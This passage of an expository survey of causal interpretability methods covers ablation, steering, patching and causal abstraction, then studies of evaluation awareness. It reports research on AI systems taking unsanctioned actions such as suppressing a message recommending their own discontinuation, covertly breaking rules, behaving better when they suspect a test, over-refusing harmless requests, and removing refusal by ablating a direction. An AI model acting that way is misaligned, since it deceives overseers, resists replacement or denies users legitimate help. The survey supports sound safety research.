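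Many of the counterweights already lowered the margin in the intact models, which is more direct evidence for standing opposition. The parameters also give some support. Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes to the residual stream with what each later direction reads from it. The slope tended to be steeper when the match was closer, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. However, the match predicted a direction's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope's steepness, and it couldn't predict the slope's sign.

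They also tried the method on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with the name movers L9H6 and L9H9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes. L10H7, which Wang and colleagues had already classified as a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.886. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.018 and −0.127.

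These results cover one true-or-false task and one circuit. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions for promoting or suppressing words for truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays doesn't indicate how common each type is elsewhere in a model. The law applies only to doses between −1 and +1, the range between the component's values on the two statements. Beyond that range, most responses flattened out, and only ten of the 68 directions kept responding linearly.

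Because of that last restriction, the law may not apply to many of the ablations that first revealed self-repair. Zero ablation uses a value outside the range whenever a component's two activations have the same sign, as 6 and 2 do, and other replacement values can fall outside it too. Ahmad and colleagues also have not shown that the law describes the attention layer that became more active in the Chinchilla model. Standing opposition is well supported for the neurons they studied, but it is still a hypothesis as a general explanation of compensation.

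Their results don't contradict the LayerNorm mechanism either. In the neurons they checked, rescaling could account for at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution. But they swapped activations, which doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream, and they say explicitly that the 4.5 per cent limit doesn't apply to deletions.

### Ways to find what one ablation misses

The OR gate and the pair P and N give different results under the available remedies. In the table, P adds 1, and N subtracts 0.7 while P is active.

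| Test | Result for A in the OR gate | Result for P |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it alone | 0 | 0.3 |
| Remove it after removing the other component | 1 | 1 |
| Lower its dose gradually | B stays the same | N's subtraction shrinks from 0.7 to 0 |
| Average over both orders of removal | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Joint ablation reveals redundancy most directly. Mueller recommends that researchers who already know one component ablate it and then test whether others have gained an effect. *Conditional Co-Ablation* searches for backup heads in this way. Overdetermination is harder to find because there may be no known component to start from. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger sets to test. Mueller suggests a greedy search, which adds one component at a time, but in an OR gate ablating any single component has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one.

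Mueller objects to accepting that a search will miss some causes, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. The omissions would then follow a pattern and bias the overall picture. Rushing and Nanda are less worried about circuit discovery. They argue that compensation is usually incomplete and that a few components matter much more than the rest, so the important ones should still stand out. Components near the cut-off are more likely to be wrongly included or excluded.

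Joint interventions can also explain a puzzling response. When Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose of the two name movers, the contribution of head L11H10 fell and then rose, contrary to the law. They suspected that L11H10 was responding to the name movers mainly through L10H7. When they also controlled L10H7, the response became nearly linear (R² rose from 0.41 to 0.97) and its slope almost quadrupled.

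Graded doses are more useful for measuring how a component responds than for finding hidden causes. They can show that N was already subtracting before the ablation and that its subtraction shrinks in proportion to P, but they can't reveal A's role in the OR gate while B is on. They also require matched prompts and several runs for each component.

Averaging a component's effect over all orders of removal gives its *Shapley value*, a term from game theory. The values for all the components add up to the effect of removing them all. In the example, P gets 0.65 and N gets −0.35, which sum to the original output of 0.3. But 0.65 is not the effect of any actual removal. An engineer who wants to delete P needs the effect of removing it while N is still in place, which is 0.3. An exact average also requires a run for every possible subset of components, which means 1,024 runs per prompt for ten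 components and more than a billion for thirty. For larger sets, a researcher has to estimate the average from a sample of orders.

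## Steering and swapping representations of a concept

A transformer's heads, neurons and layers are separate components, which makes them easy to ablate, but a concept such as harmfulness may not sit in any one of them. Researchers therefore often look for a direction in activation space that tracks the concept, and steer the model along it. If the behaviour changes, they can claim that the direction can produce it, but this doesn't show that the direction produced the behaviour in ordinary runs, without steering.

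The further claim requires that ordinary prompts differ along the direction, and that later layers respond to differences of that size through a route that is active without intervention. Most disputes about steering and swapping are about this route.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They extracted a direction from each model in three steps:

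1. They ran the model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the positions between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply.
2. For each layer and position, they subtracted the average harmless activation from the average harmful one. Each difference was a candidate vector **r**.
3. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind and kept the one that best removed refusal when ablated and induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little.

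To induce refusal, they added **r** to the residual stream at the layer **r** came from, at every word position. To remove refusal, they scaled **r** to length 1 (written **r̂**) and replaced each activation **x** with **x** − (**r̂**·**x**)**r̂**, at every layer and position. For example, if **r̂** = (0.6, 0.8) and **x** = (5, 0), the position of **x** along **r̂** is 3. The ablation changes **x** to (3.2, −2.4), whose position along **r̂** is 0.

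Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. After the ablation, they refused less often and wrote unsafe replies. Adding **r** made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". This search doesn't show whether a reply is harmful, so they also had a second model judge the replies.

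The addition experiment supports the claim that the direction can produce refusal. Adding **r** at the layer and position where the researchers measured it moves the average harmless activation exactly to the average harmful one, so the size of the change there is not arbitrary. But they added it at every position, including ones where harmful and harmless prompts may not differ in this way. The ablation is better evidence about ordinary runs, because it shows that refusals of real harmful requests depended on the models' ability to represent this direction. However, it sets the activation's component along **r** to zero, which may not be the value that harmless prompts produce.

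Joshi and colleagues cite the paper as an example of associational evidence reported in causal language. That criticism doesn't apply to these two experiments, which are both interventions. The word "single" in the title is more open to criticism, since neither experiment rules out other directions that would have the same effect.

### Other directions for refusal

According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later found cones spanning several dimensions in which every direction can mediate refusal. Directions in a cone can overlap, so ablating one may also remove part of another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore argue that researchers must account for both linear and nonlinear effects before calling two directions separate mechanisms.

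*Minionese* also describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who extracted a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Arditi and colleagues contrasted harmful requests, which the models mostly refused, with harmless ones, which they mostly answered, so that contrast alone can't separate harmfulness from refusal.

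*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal, including refusals based on safety, a missing ability or a vague request. The directions differed, with those for safety and content policy closer to one another than to the rest, but steering along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. Ablation showed that several components of refusal remained. The paper attributes this pattern to a core of features shared by all the categories, plus category-specific features that affect the style of the refusal. If distinct directions have nearly the same steering effect, that effect can't show which of them the model used on a given request.

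### A patch that opens a dormant route

A researcher can also patch along a direction, taking only the position along it from another input. If **h** is the activation on the current input, **h′** the activation on the other input and **v** a direction of length 1, the patched activation is:

**h** + (**v**·**h′** − **v**·**h**)**v**

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can have the expected effect through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Its smallest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. The network has three hidden neurons with activations (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃. Neuron 1 varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. Neuron 2 is connected but dormant (always 0). Neuron 3 carries x to the output.

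Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, so that **h** = (1, 0, 1) and **h′** = (5, 0, 5).

| Direction patched | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Their difference, (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along the direction that weights neurons 1 and 2 equally changes the output to 5, just as patching neuron 3 does. The difference in neuron 1's activation between the two inputs determines how far the patch moves the activation along this direction, and that movement activates neuron 2, which no input does. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that this direction carries x.

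The last row suggests another possible reading, in which both directions carry x and their effects normally cancel. The sum direction raises the output by 4 and the difference direction lowers it by 4. Patching the two neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1, which fits either reading.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 influence the name movers through a residual-stream signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers searched for a direction that carries this signal, both in the residual stream after layer 8 and in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly. They used *distributed alignment search*, which adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the intended outputs as reliably as possible.

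They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names. The table shows the percentage fall in the logit difference and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the model switched to the wrong name. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name had the higher logit on average after patching.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
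| All activations there | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| The connected part of that direction | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
| The disconnected part | 0% (0.0%) | 13.9% (0.4%) |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the output. The search had found a direction that relies on those dimensions. Removing its disconnected part cut the effect from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent, whereas the direction in the residual stream lost little in the equivalent test. (No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later component, so for that test the researchers counted as disconnected whatever the name movers' attention queries don't read.)

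Makelov and colleagues doubt that the MLP contains real signals that happen to cancel. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction depends little on what the MLP learned. They also expect such directions in nearly every MLP that lies between two components exchanging a signal, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where no skip connection from an earlier layer can bypass a patch, and checking more than the final output.

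### The reply and the remaining dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". A network's ordinary activations vary in many dimensions, and the next step ignores some of that variation. A direction that describes the variation faithfully can therefore have a disconnected part.

They apply the test to neuron 3 in the copying network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along the full direction changes the output from 1 to 5, but patching with only the connected part changes it to 1.8. Only 20 per cent of the effect remains, so the test rejects a good direction.

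That figure depends on a choice of scale. Makelov and colleagues define the test as a patch along the line through the connected part, which means scaling that part to length 1. In this network the scaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues suggest in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The illusory direction's connected part lies on the same line, so it also gives 5 and passes. Without the scaling, the illusory direction keeps 40 per cent of its effect, twice as much as the good one. Neither version of the test can separate the two directions in the copying network, which supports Wu and colleagues' general criticism better than their own calculation does. The test may still be useful in GPT-2, where the connected dimensions number in the hundreds and removing the disconnected part made a large difference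 in the MLP but not in the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also question whether there was any effect in the MLP to explain. GPT-2 small gives the right name on 91.6 per cent of prompts, and the MLP patch made it switch names on only 4.2 per cent. Wu and colleagues read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a percentage fall in the logit difference can look large when the probabilities have barely changed. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model's answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that shifts half the log-odds matters even if it can't change the answer by itself.

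In a second set of examples, one-dimensional patches changed the facts that a larger model recalled. Wu and colleagues object that the search for a direction used a single pair of facts for both training and testing. A direction trained this way need only make the model return the second fact's answer, and would probably fail on other facts.

The two groups' measurements agree. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-order search, they obtained about 70 per cent switches in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The groups disagree about whether a direction with a disconnected part tells us anything about how the model works. Makelov and colleagues concede that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that rotating the coordinates of the copying network turns the illusory direction into the faithful one. Their argument depends on treating heads and MLPs as meaningful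 units, which rules out rotations that mix them. The most relevant number for the claim about ordinary runs is the −8 per cent from patching the whole MLP. Passing the natural difference between the two prompts through this MLP alone did not push the model towards the wrong name. This result does not show whether the MLP carried no signal or two signals that cancelled out.

### Testing a whole algorithm

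Distributed alignment search comes from a research programme called *causal abstraction*, in which researchers test whether a network carries out an algorithm they have specified. They match each of the algorithm's variables to some part of the network's activations, swap those activations between inputs, and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm's would.

Suppose a task has four inputs, and the answer is yes if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. One algorithm computes L, which is true if the first two inputs match, and R, which is true if the last two match, and answers yes if L and R have the same value. On the input (a, a, b, c), L is true and R is false, so the algorithm answers no. On a second input, (d, e, f, f), L is false. If the algorithm is run on the first input but L is set to its value from the second, L and R are both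 false and the answer changes to yes. The researcher then runs the network on the first input, replaces the activations matched to L with their values on the second input, and checks whether the network also answers yes. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

A researcher can match L to a set of neurons or use an *alignment map* to convert the activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for L. With a map, the researcher swaps the coordinates for L and converts the result back into activations. Distributed alignment search usually learns a linear map, on the assumption that the network stores each variable in a linear subspace.

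This design tests much more than steering does, because the algorithm predicts a particular answer for every pair of inputs. But the researcher trains the map to make the swaps succeed. Lin and Liu therefore point out that the method assumes, without stating it, that this search finds genuine matches rather than statistical artefacts.

### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this assumption fails completely if the map can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some map gives a perfect match:

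- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result covers swaps whose values come from running actual inputs, the kind researchers normally use. Sutter and colleagues think the conditions are reasonable, and they show that the second condition holds almost surely for a transformer with random weights, ignoring numerical rounding. The third may fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce every output.

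The second and third conditions show why the proof works. If every input produces distinct activations, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from them. If every output is reachable, the map can also produce an activation that leads the later layers to the answer the algorithm requires. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

Researchers can find such maps in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on the equality task. With linear maps, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer for two of the algorithms they tried, which would suggest that L and R are no longer available there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80 per cent even in untrained networks with random weights.

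They obtained similar results with Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models with random weights at every size tested, down to 31 million parameters. The theorem doesn't cover these random models, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in the proof as a form of extreme overfitting. Their learned maps did succeed on separate test data, though, so testing on new examples of the same task doesn't remove the problem. The method failed for an algorithm that copies the first input into a variable. Accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map, which they attribute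 to the maps still being too simple.

If the map is restricted to linear functions, the proof no longer applies and a successful match is more informative. In the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But the restriction assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that models store some concepts nonlinearly. It also does not fully protect against misleading results, since Makelov and colleagues found their MLP direction through a linear search. A perfect match from a flexible map adds to the problem of competing explanations that Méloux and colleagues found by exhaustive search. Running the same search on a model with random weights is a useful control.

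### Activations that no input produces

The copying network gave the right output for the wrong reason because the patch created the activation (3, 2, 1), which no input can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that most interventions risk creating such activations. Suppose the activations for a class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin in a two-dimensional space. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies 1.41 from the origin, outside the disc. Swapping coordinates between activations will eventually produce a point outside the region that the inputs' activations fill, unless that region is a box aligned with the axes.

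They measured the effect for three common methods, including patching along a difference in averages and distributed alignment search. In each case, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than natural samples were from each other. They stress that this alone doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. If the later layers ignore the unnatural part of a change, that part doesn't undermine a claim about the output.

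Their example of a harmful case uses a difference in averages, the same kind of vector as the refusal direction. Three units read a four-number activation **h** and output zero if their sum is negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The network chooses class A if the units' outputs add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. Each class has two inputs, and the average for A minus the average for B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

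| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first input: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second input: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first input: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second input: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second input, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

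Steering changes the classification of both B inputs to A, so the vector can produce that classification. On the first input, it does so entirely through unit 3. That unit is inactive on every natural input, so the network can't be using it to classify natural inputs as A.

An unnatural activation can also have effects that a test misses. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, which depends on unit 3 and on a number supplied by the context. When that number is low, the network classifies the steered input as A, as intended, so a researcher who tested only low values would find no problem. When the number is 0.8, the network classifies the steered input as C, although it would never classify a natural input as C in that context.

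One safeguard moves the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. Here that mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both steered inputs, and its total is 0, so neither counts as A any longer. Grant and colleagues take this to confirm that the original effect came from leaving the natural region. But no input produces the mixture either, and it falls outside class A even though it is the average of the two class-A activations. The correction also cancels the change that ran through unit 1, which class A does use.

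The correction they develop further is applied during the search for a direction. For each swap, they average natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of values. They then add a penalty, the *counterfactual latent loss*, that grows with the distance between the swapped activation and this average. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the swapped activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

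Grant and colleagues tested a version of the penalty limited to the relevant directions, using artificial data with ten classes. It reduced the distance between swapped and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The alignments also worked better on classes left out of training, and the distance during training explained 73 per cent of the variance across runs in accuracy on those classes. This is encouraging, but the evidence about new classes comes only from small artificial tasks. The penalty also treats harmless and harmful departures alike, and they say that a smaller distance doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay inactive. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions depart from natural activations and repeat them in varied contexts.

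### Where a fact is and where an edit works

The same issue arose earlier in a dispute about stored facts. In *causal tracing*, a researcher adds random noise to the words that name a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model no longer answers "Paris". The researcher then restores one activation at a time to see which brings the answer back. Meng and colleagues (2022) used this form of denoising to locate facts in particular MLP layers. They also introduced ROME, which slightly changes one MLP's weights so that the model gives a different answer. A successful edit seemed to confirm that the fact was stored there.

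Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that where causal tracing locates a fact is a poor guide to where editing works. Edits also succeeded in layers where tracing gave no sign of the fact. They note that many papers had checked a location by editing it, and that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the tracing signal is stronger, whether editing somewhere else could change the behaviour, or whether the chosen place is the best one to edit.

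Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction in the MLP's activations. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the intervention produced less than a thousandth of the possible increase in the new answer's probability. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a dormant route through an MLP, whether or not that MLP stored the fact.

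They don't count this against ROME as an editing method, since an edit is supposed to change the model. Someone replacing "Paris" with "Rome" can try several layers and keep the edit that works best, provided they also check related facts. But a successful edit is only weak evidence about how the unedited model recalled "Paris".

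## Changing prompts and written reasoning: the case of evaluation awareness

Experiments on activations require access to a model's internals, but anyone who can send text to a model can change its prompt and compare the replies. Prompt experiments also avoid the unnatural activations that patching and steering can produce, since every activation comes from a real input. However, changing a prompt usually changes more than one thing the model might respond to.

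### Twelve features of a situation

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, studied what leads language models to take unsanctioned actions, roughly those that people would disapprove of. They built 11 simulated settings in which a model could take such an action. In one, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message recommending that the company discontinue the assistant. The researchers varied 12 factors, six of which they call strategic because they should matter to a system pursuing its own goals.

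| Strategic factors | Non-strategic factors |
|---|---|
| A goal stated in the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) | Instructions to avoid misaligned behaviour |
| A conflict between the AI's goal and people's goals | Instructions to act independently or to consult people |
| A threat to replace or restrict the AI | Instructions on how to reason |
| Human review of the AI's actions | Amount of irrelevant material |
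| Whether the unsanctioned action would work | Date of the scenario |
| Whether people can read the AI's reasoning | Name of the tag that marks the reasoning |

They drew the value of each factor at random, independently of the others, and collected 628,653 runs from 23 models. Because of the random draw, no confounder can drive both a factor and the behaviour. Comparing runs with and without a goal conflict therefore identifies the conflict's average effect in these settings. To estimate all the effects together, they fitted the equation

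P(unsanctioned action) = 1/(1 + e^(−(b + c₁ + … + c₁₂)))

where b is a baseline for the model and setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor's current value. They report effects as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds of an unsanctioned action, which raises a probability of 1 per cent to about 2, or a probability of 33 per cent to about 50. An odds ratio therefore doesn't give the size of a counterfactual difference until someone specifies the starting rate. The equation also adds the contributions together, so if a threat mattered only when goals conflicted, the single figure for threats would be wrong both with and without a conflict.

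The largest effects came from stated goals, goal conflicts, instructions against actions people would disapprove of, and instructions about independence. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect in one model and setting, it increased unsanctioned behaviour in 92 per cent of cases. Whether the action would work made little difference. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that the models respond more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences, but they concede that they often described conflicts over several paragraphs and gave subtler signals about whether the action would work.

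The researchers also calculated how much of the equation's predictive power came from the strategic factors. Suppose the strategic factors improve the equation's fit by 60 units on their own, the non-strategic factors by 50, and all 12 together by 100 (invented figures). The strategic factors add 60 units if they enter the equation first and 100 − 50 = 50 if they enter second. The average is 55 of the 100 units, so their share is 55 per cent. This is a Shapley value, applied to groups of factors instead of components. In the study, the share was slightly over half on average and between 30 and 70 per cent for most models. This share depends on how strongly the researchers chose to vary each factor, and they say its meaning is unclear.

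Unsanctioned behaviour was rare. The first versions of the settings typically produced none, so Järviniemi and colleagues revised them to elicit more. Claude Opus 4.5 still produced none in nine of the 11 final settings. Revising settings in this way can bias a comparison. Suppose a researcher edits a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, then deletes the threat and sees less misbehaviour. Some of that drop would probably follow any deletion, because the researcher tuned the scenario to that exact wording. To limit this problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tested their revisions on randomly drawn combinations of factors and randomly chosen models. This protects comparisons between factors, but the settings remain unlike ordinary use.

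### One change to the text, several differences

In one setting, a user asks an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The recent Claude models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict, but often didn't when there was. The transcripts suggest an innocent explanation, because the models often asked for clarification first. There is good evidence for the counterfactual claim that goal conflict reduced compliance, but not for the claim that it did so through a goal of the model's own.

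A goal conflict may also make a scenario look staged. In the Claude 4.5 models, adding one at most doubled or halved the odds that the model would mention a possible test. Human review and whether the action would work had effects of similar size. The measured effect of a goal conflict therefore includes any effect it has by making the model suspect a test. If that suspicion makes the model more careful, goal conflicts could have a larger effect in situations the model takes to be real.

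Instructions about reasoning create the same problem. *Propensity Inference* includes an instruction to analyse the situation and what it implies for the AI's ability to keep pursuing its goals. This instruction might encourage strategic planning, but it might also lead the model to notice that the situation is artificial. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that deleting instructions to reflect in this way eliminated awareness of the test even in capable models. Researchers can separate such effects by adding one clause at a time, as Jonnalagadda (2026) does with prompts that describe an evaluation.

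Discarding every run in which the model mentions a test can bias a comparison between two prompts. The prompt affects whether the model mentions a test, so the remaining runs may no longer be comparable, even though the researcher assigned the prompts at random. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) applied this filter when comparing cues in a user's message with cues in a software tool's output. Filtering reduced the difference by no more than 0.002 in any model. The paper concludes that flagged awareness doesn't explain the difference, but acknowledges that selection and errors in flagging could still affect the result.

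### Three numbers for one statement

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. This reasoning sometimes contains a remark such as "this appears to be a test", which is called *verbalised evaluation awareness*. Developers worry that a model that recognises a test will behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make safety scores misleading.

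The question "how much does mentioning a test raise refusal?" has several answers. Suppose a model receives harmful requests and mentions a test in 10 per cent of runs.

| Runs | Share of runs | Refusal rate | Refusal rate had the statement been absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the statement | 10% | 80% | 50% |
| Without the statement | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| All | 100% | 44% | 41% |

Runs with the statement end in refusal 40 points more often than runs without it. Only 30 of those points are an effect of the statement, because the same runs would have ended in refusal 50 per cent of the time without it. Over all runs, the statement adds 0.1 × 30 = 3 points. A researcher could correctly report 40, 30 or 3 for the same model, provided the report specified the estimand.

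Aranguri and Bloom (2026) studied open-weight models in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), summarising that study in *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, report that the models verbalised evaluation awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs. Even if verbalising it caused the whole difference, the highest figures would add only about 1.1 percentage points (0.06 × 18) to the overall refusal rate. The effect could be larger on individual benchmarks, where models can verbalise evaluation awareness much more often.

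None of these numbers measures the difference between a model's behaviour in testing and in deployment. Because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, deleting the statement might not remove the recognition.

### Sorting natural runs

The simplest design is to run a model many times and compare the runs that contain the statement with those that don't. The prompt is a confounder, because a crudely worded request for bomb instructions may provoke both the statement and a refusal. Bharadwaj and Kirk therefore compare runs on the same prompt, using only prompts that produce both kinds of run.

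In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests. They took the requests from FORTRESS, a set of safety tests on national security and public safety, and chose those that produced the most evaluation awareness. They sorted the model's statements of evaluation awareness by what the user was supposedly testing, such as capabilities (e.g. the ability to follow instructions) or safety (e.g. the model's limits).

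| Statement in the reasoning | Share of runs | Refusal, all runs pooled | Refusal, each prompt weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 34.7% | 38.8% |
| Capabilities | 10.4% | 42.6% | 48.7% |
| Safety | 10.9% | 79.8% | 73.6% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% | 59.0% |
| Unspecified | 4.0% | 77.2% | 69.8% |

The gap between runs with a safety statement and runs with no statement is 45 points when the runs are pooled and 35 when each prompt counts equally, so part of the pooled gap comes from which prompts produce which statements. The 35-point gap still compares partly different sets of prompts, because some prompts never produced a safety statement.

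Comparing runs on one prompt removes the prompt as a confounder, but the earlier reasoning can still be one. Two runs on the same prompt differ because the model generates text partly at random. If one run begins by describing the request as an attempt to obtain weapons, that description may lead to both a remark about being tested and a refusal. The remark would then predict refusal without affecting it.

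### Inserting and deleting the statement

To remove this confounding, a researcher can edit the reasoning and let the model continue from the edited text. Inserting a statement shows what effect it would have in runs that didn't contain one, while deleting a statement shows what effect it had in the runs where it occurred, which are the runs that determine its contribution to a safety score.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models Has Limited Effect on Behaviour*, inserted and deleted statements about evaluation in the written reasoning of eight open-weight models. For insertion, they put a sentence about evaluation at the start of the reasoning or about a third of the way through. Any inserted sentence might disturb the model, so the control runs used a sentence about the model's own thinking that didn't mention evaluation. For deletion, they cut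 the reasoning just before the first statement about evaluation and let the model continue, repeating this until it finished without mentioning a test. In the control runs, the model continued from just after the statement.

Deletion is hard to carry out because the model may write the statement again. Zhuang and Aranguri had Qwen3-32B continue from just before and just after the statement. In 66 per cent of the continuations from before it, the model wrote a statement of the same kind, often in the next sentence. If a statement raises the refusal rate by 30 percentage points and a replacement has the same effect, the experiment would find a difference of only about 10 points, because only 34 per cent of the "deleted" runs would lack such a statement. Zhuang and Aranguri concluded that they couldn't interpret this test.

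Repeating the continuation until no statement of awareness appears avoids that dilution but introduces selection. Knecht and colleagues often reached their limit of 20 attempts, and an analysis that leaves out those runs loses the cases in which awareness was hardest to remove. The successful continuations may also differ in other ways, since the model may have taken the request at face value when its reasoning never returns to testing.

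Insertion doesn't have these problems, but the inserted sentence may not fit the surrounding reasoning. The model might ignore a generic remark about evaluation, yet respond to one it wrote itself after noticing something odd in the prompt.

### Why two studies disagree

Knecht and colleagues found small effects. They report effect sizes as Cohen's ω, which measures how much two distributions of answers differ. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. Inserting the statement a third of the way through produced an ω of at most 0.06 on any of four benchmarks, and deleting it produced at most 0.12. In natural runs, the share of any type of answer shifted by at most 3.7 percentage points.

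Aranguri and Bloom reached a different conclusion about Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, on FORTRESS. They continued the reasoning from just before and just after the statement and found, according to Zhuang and Aranguri, that the statement itself caused the change in compliance. The model refused more often in runs that contained it.

Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*, edited the reasoning of OpenAI models and measured covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking a rule. Removing mentions of being evaluated from the reasoning increased covert behaviour, and inserting them reduced it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers these tests.

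| | Knecht and colleagues | Aranguri and Bloom | Schoen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Eight open-weight models | Kimi K2.5 in the causal test | OpenAI models |
| Outcome | Harmfulness, alignment, moral and political answers | Refusal on FORTRESS | Covert behaviour |
| Edit | Insert; delete and repeat until absent | Continue from before or after the statement | Insert and remove |
| Result | Small shifts | More refusal with the statement | Less covert behaviour with the statement |

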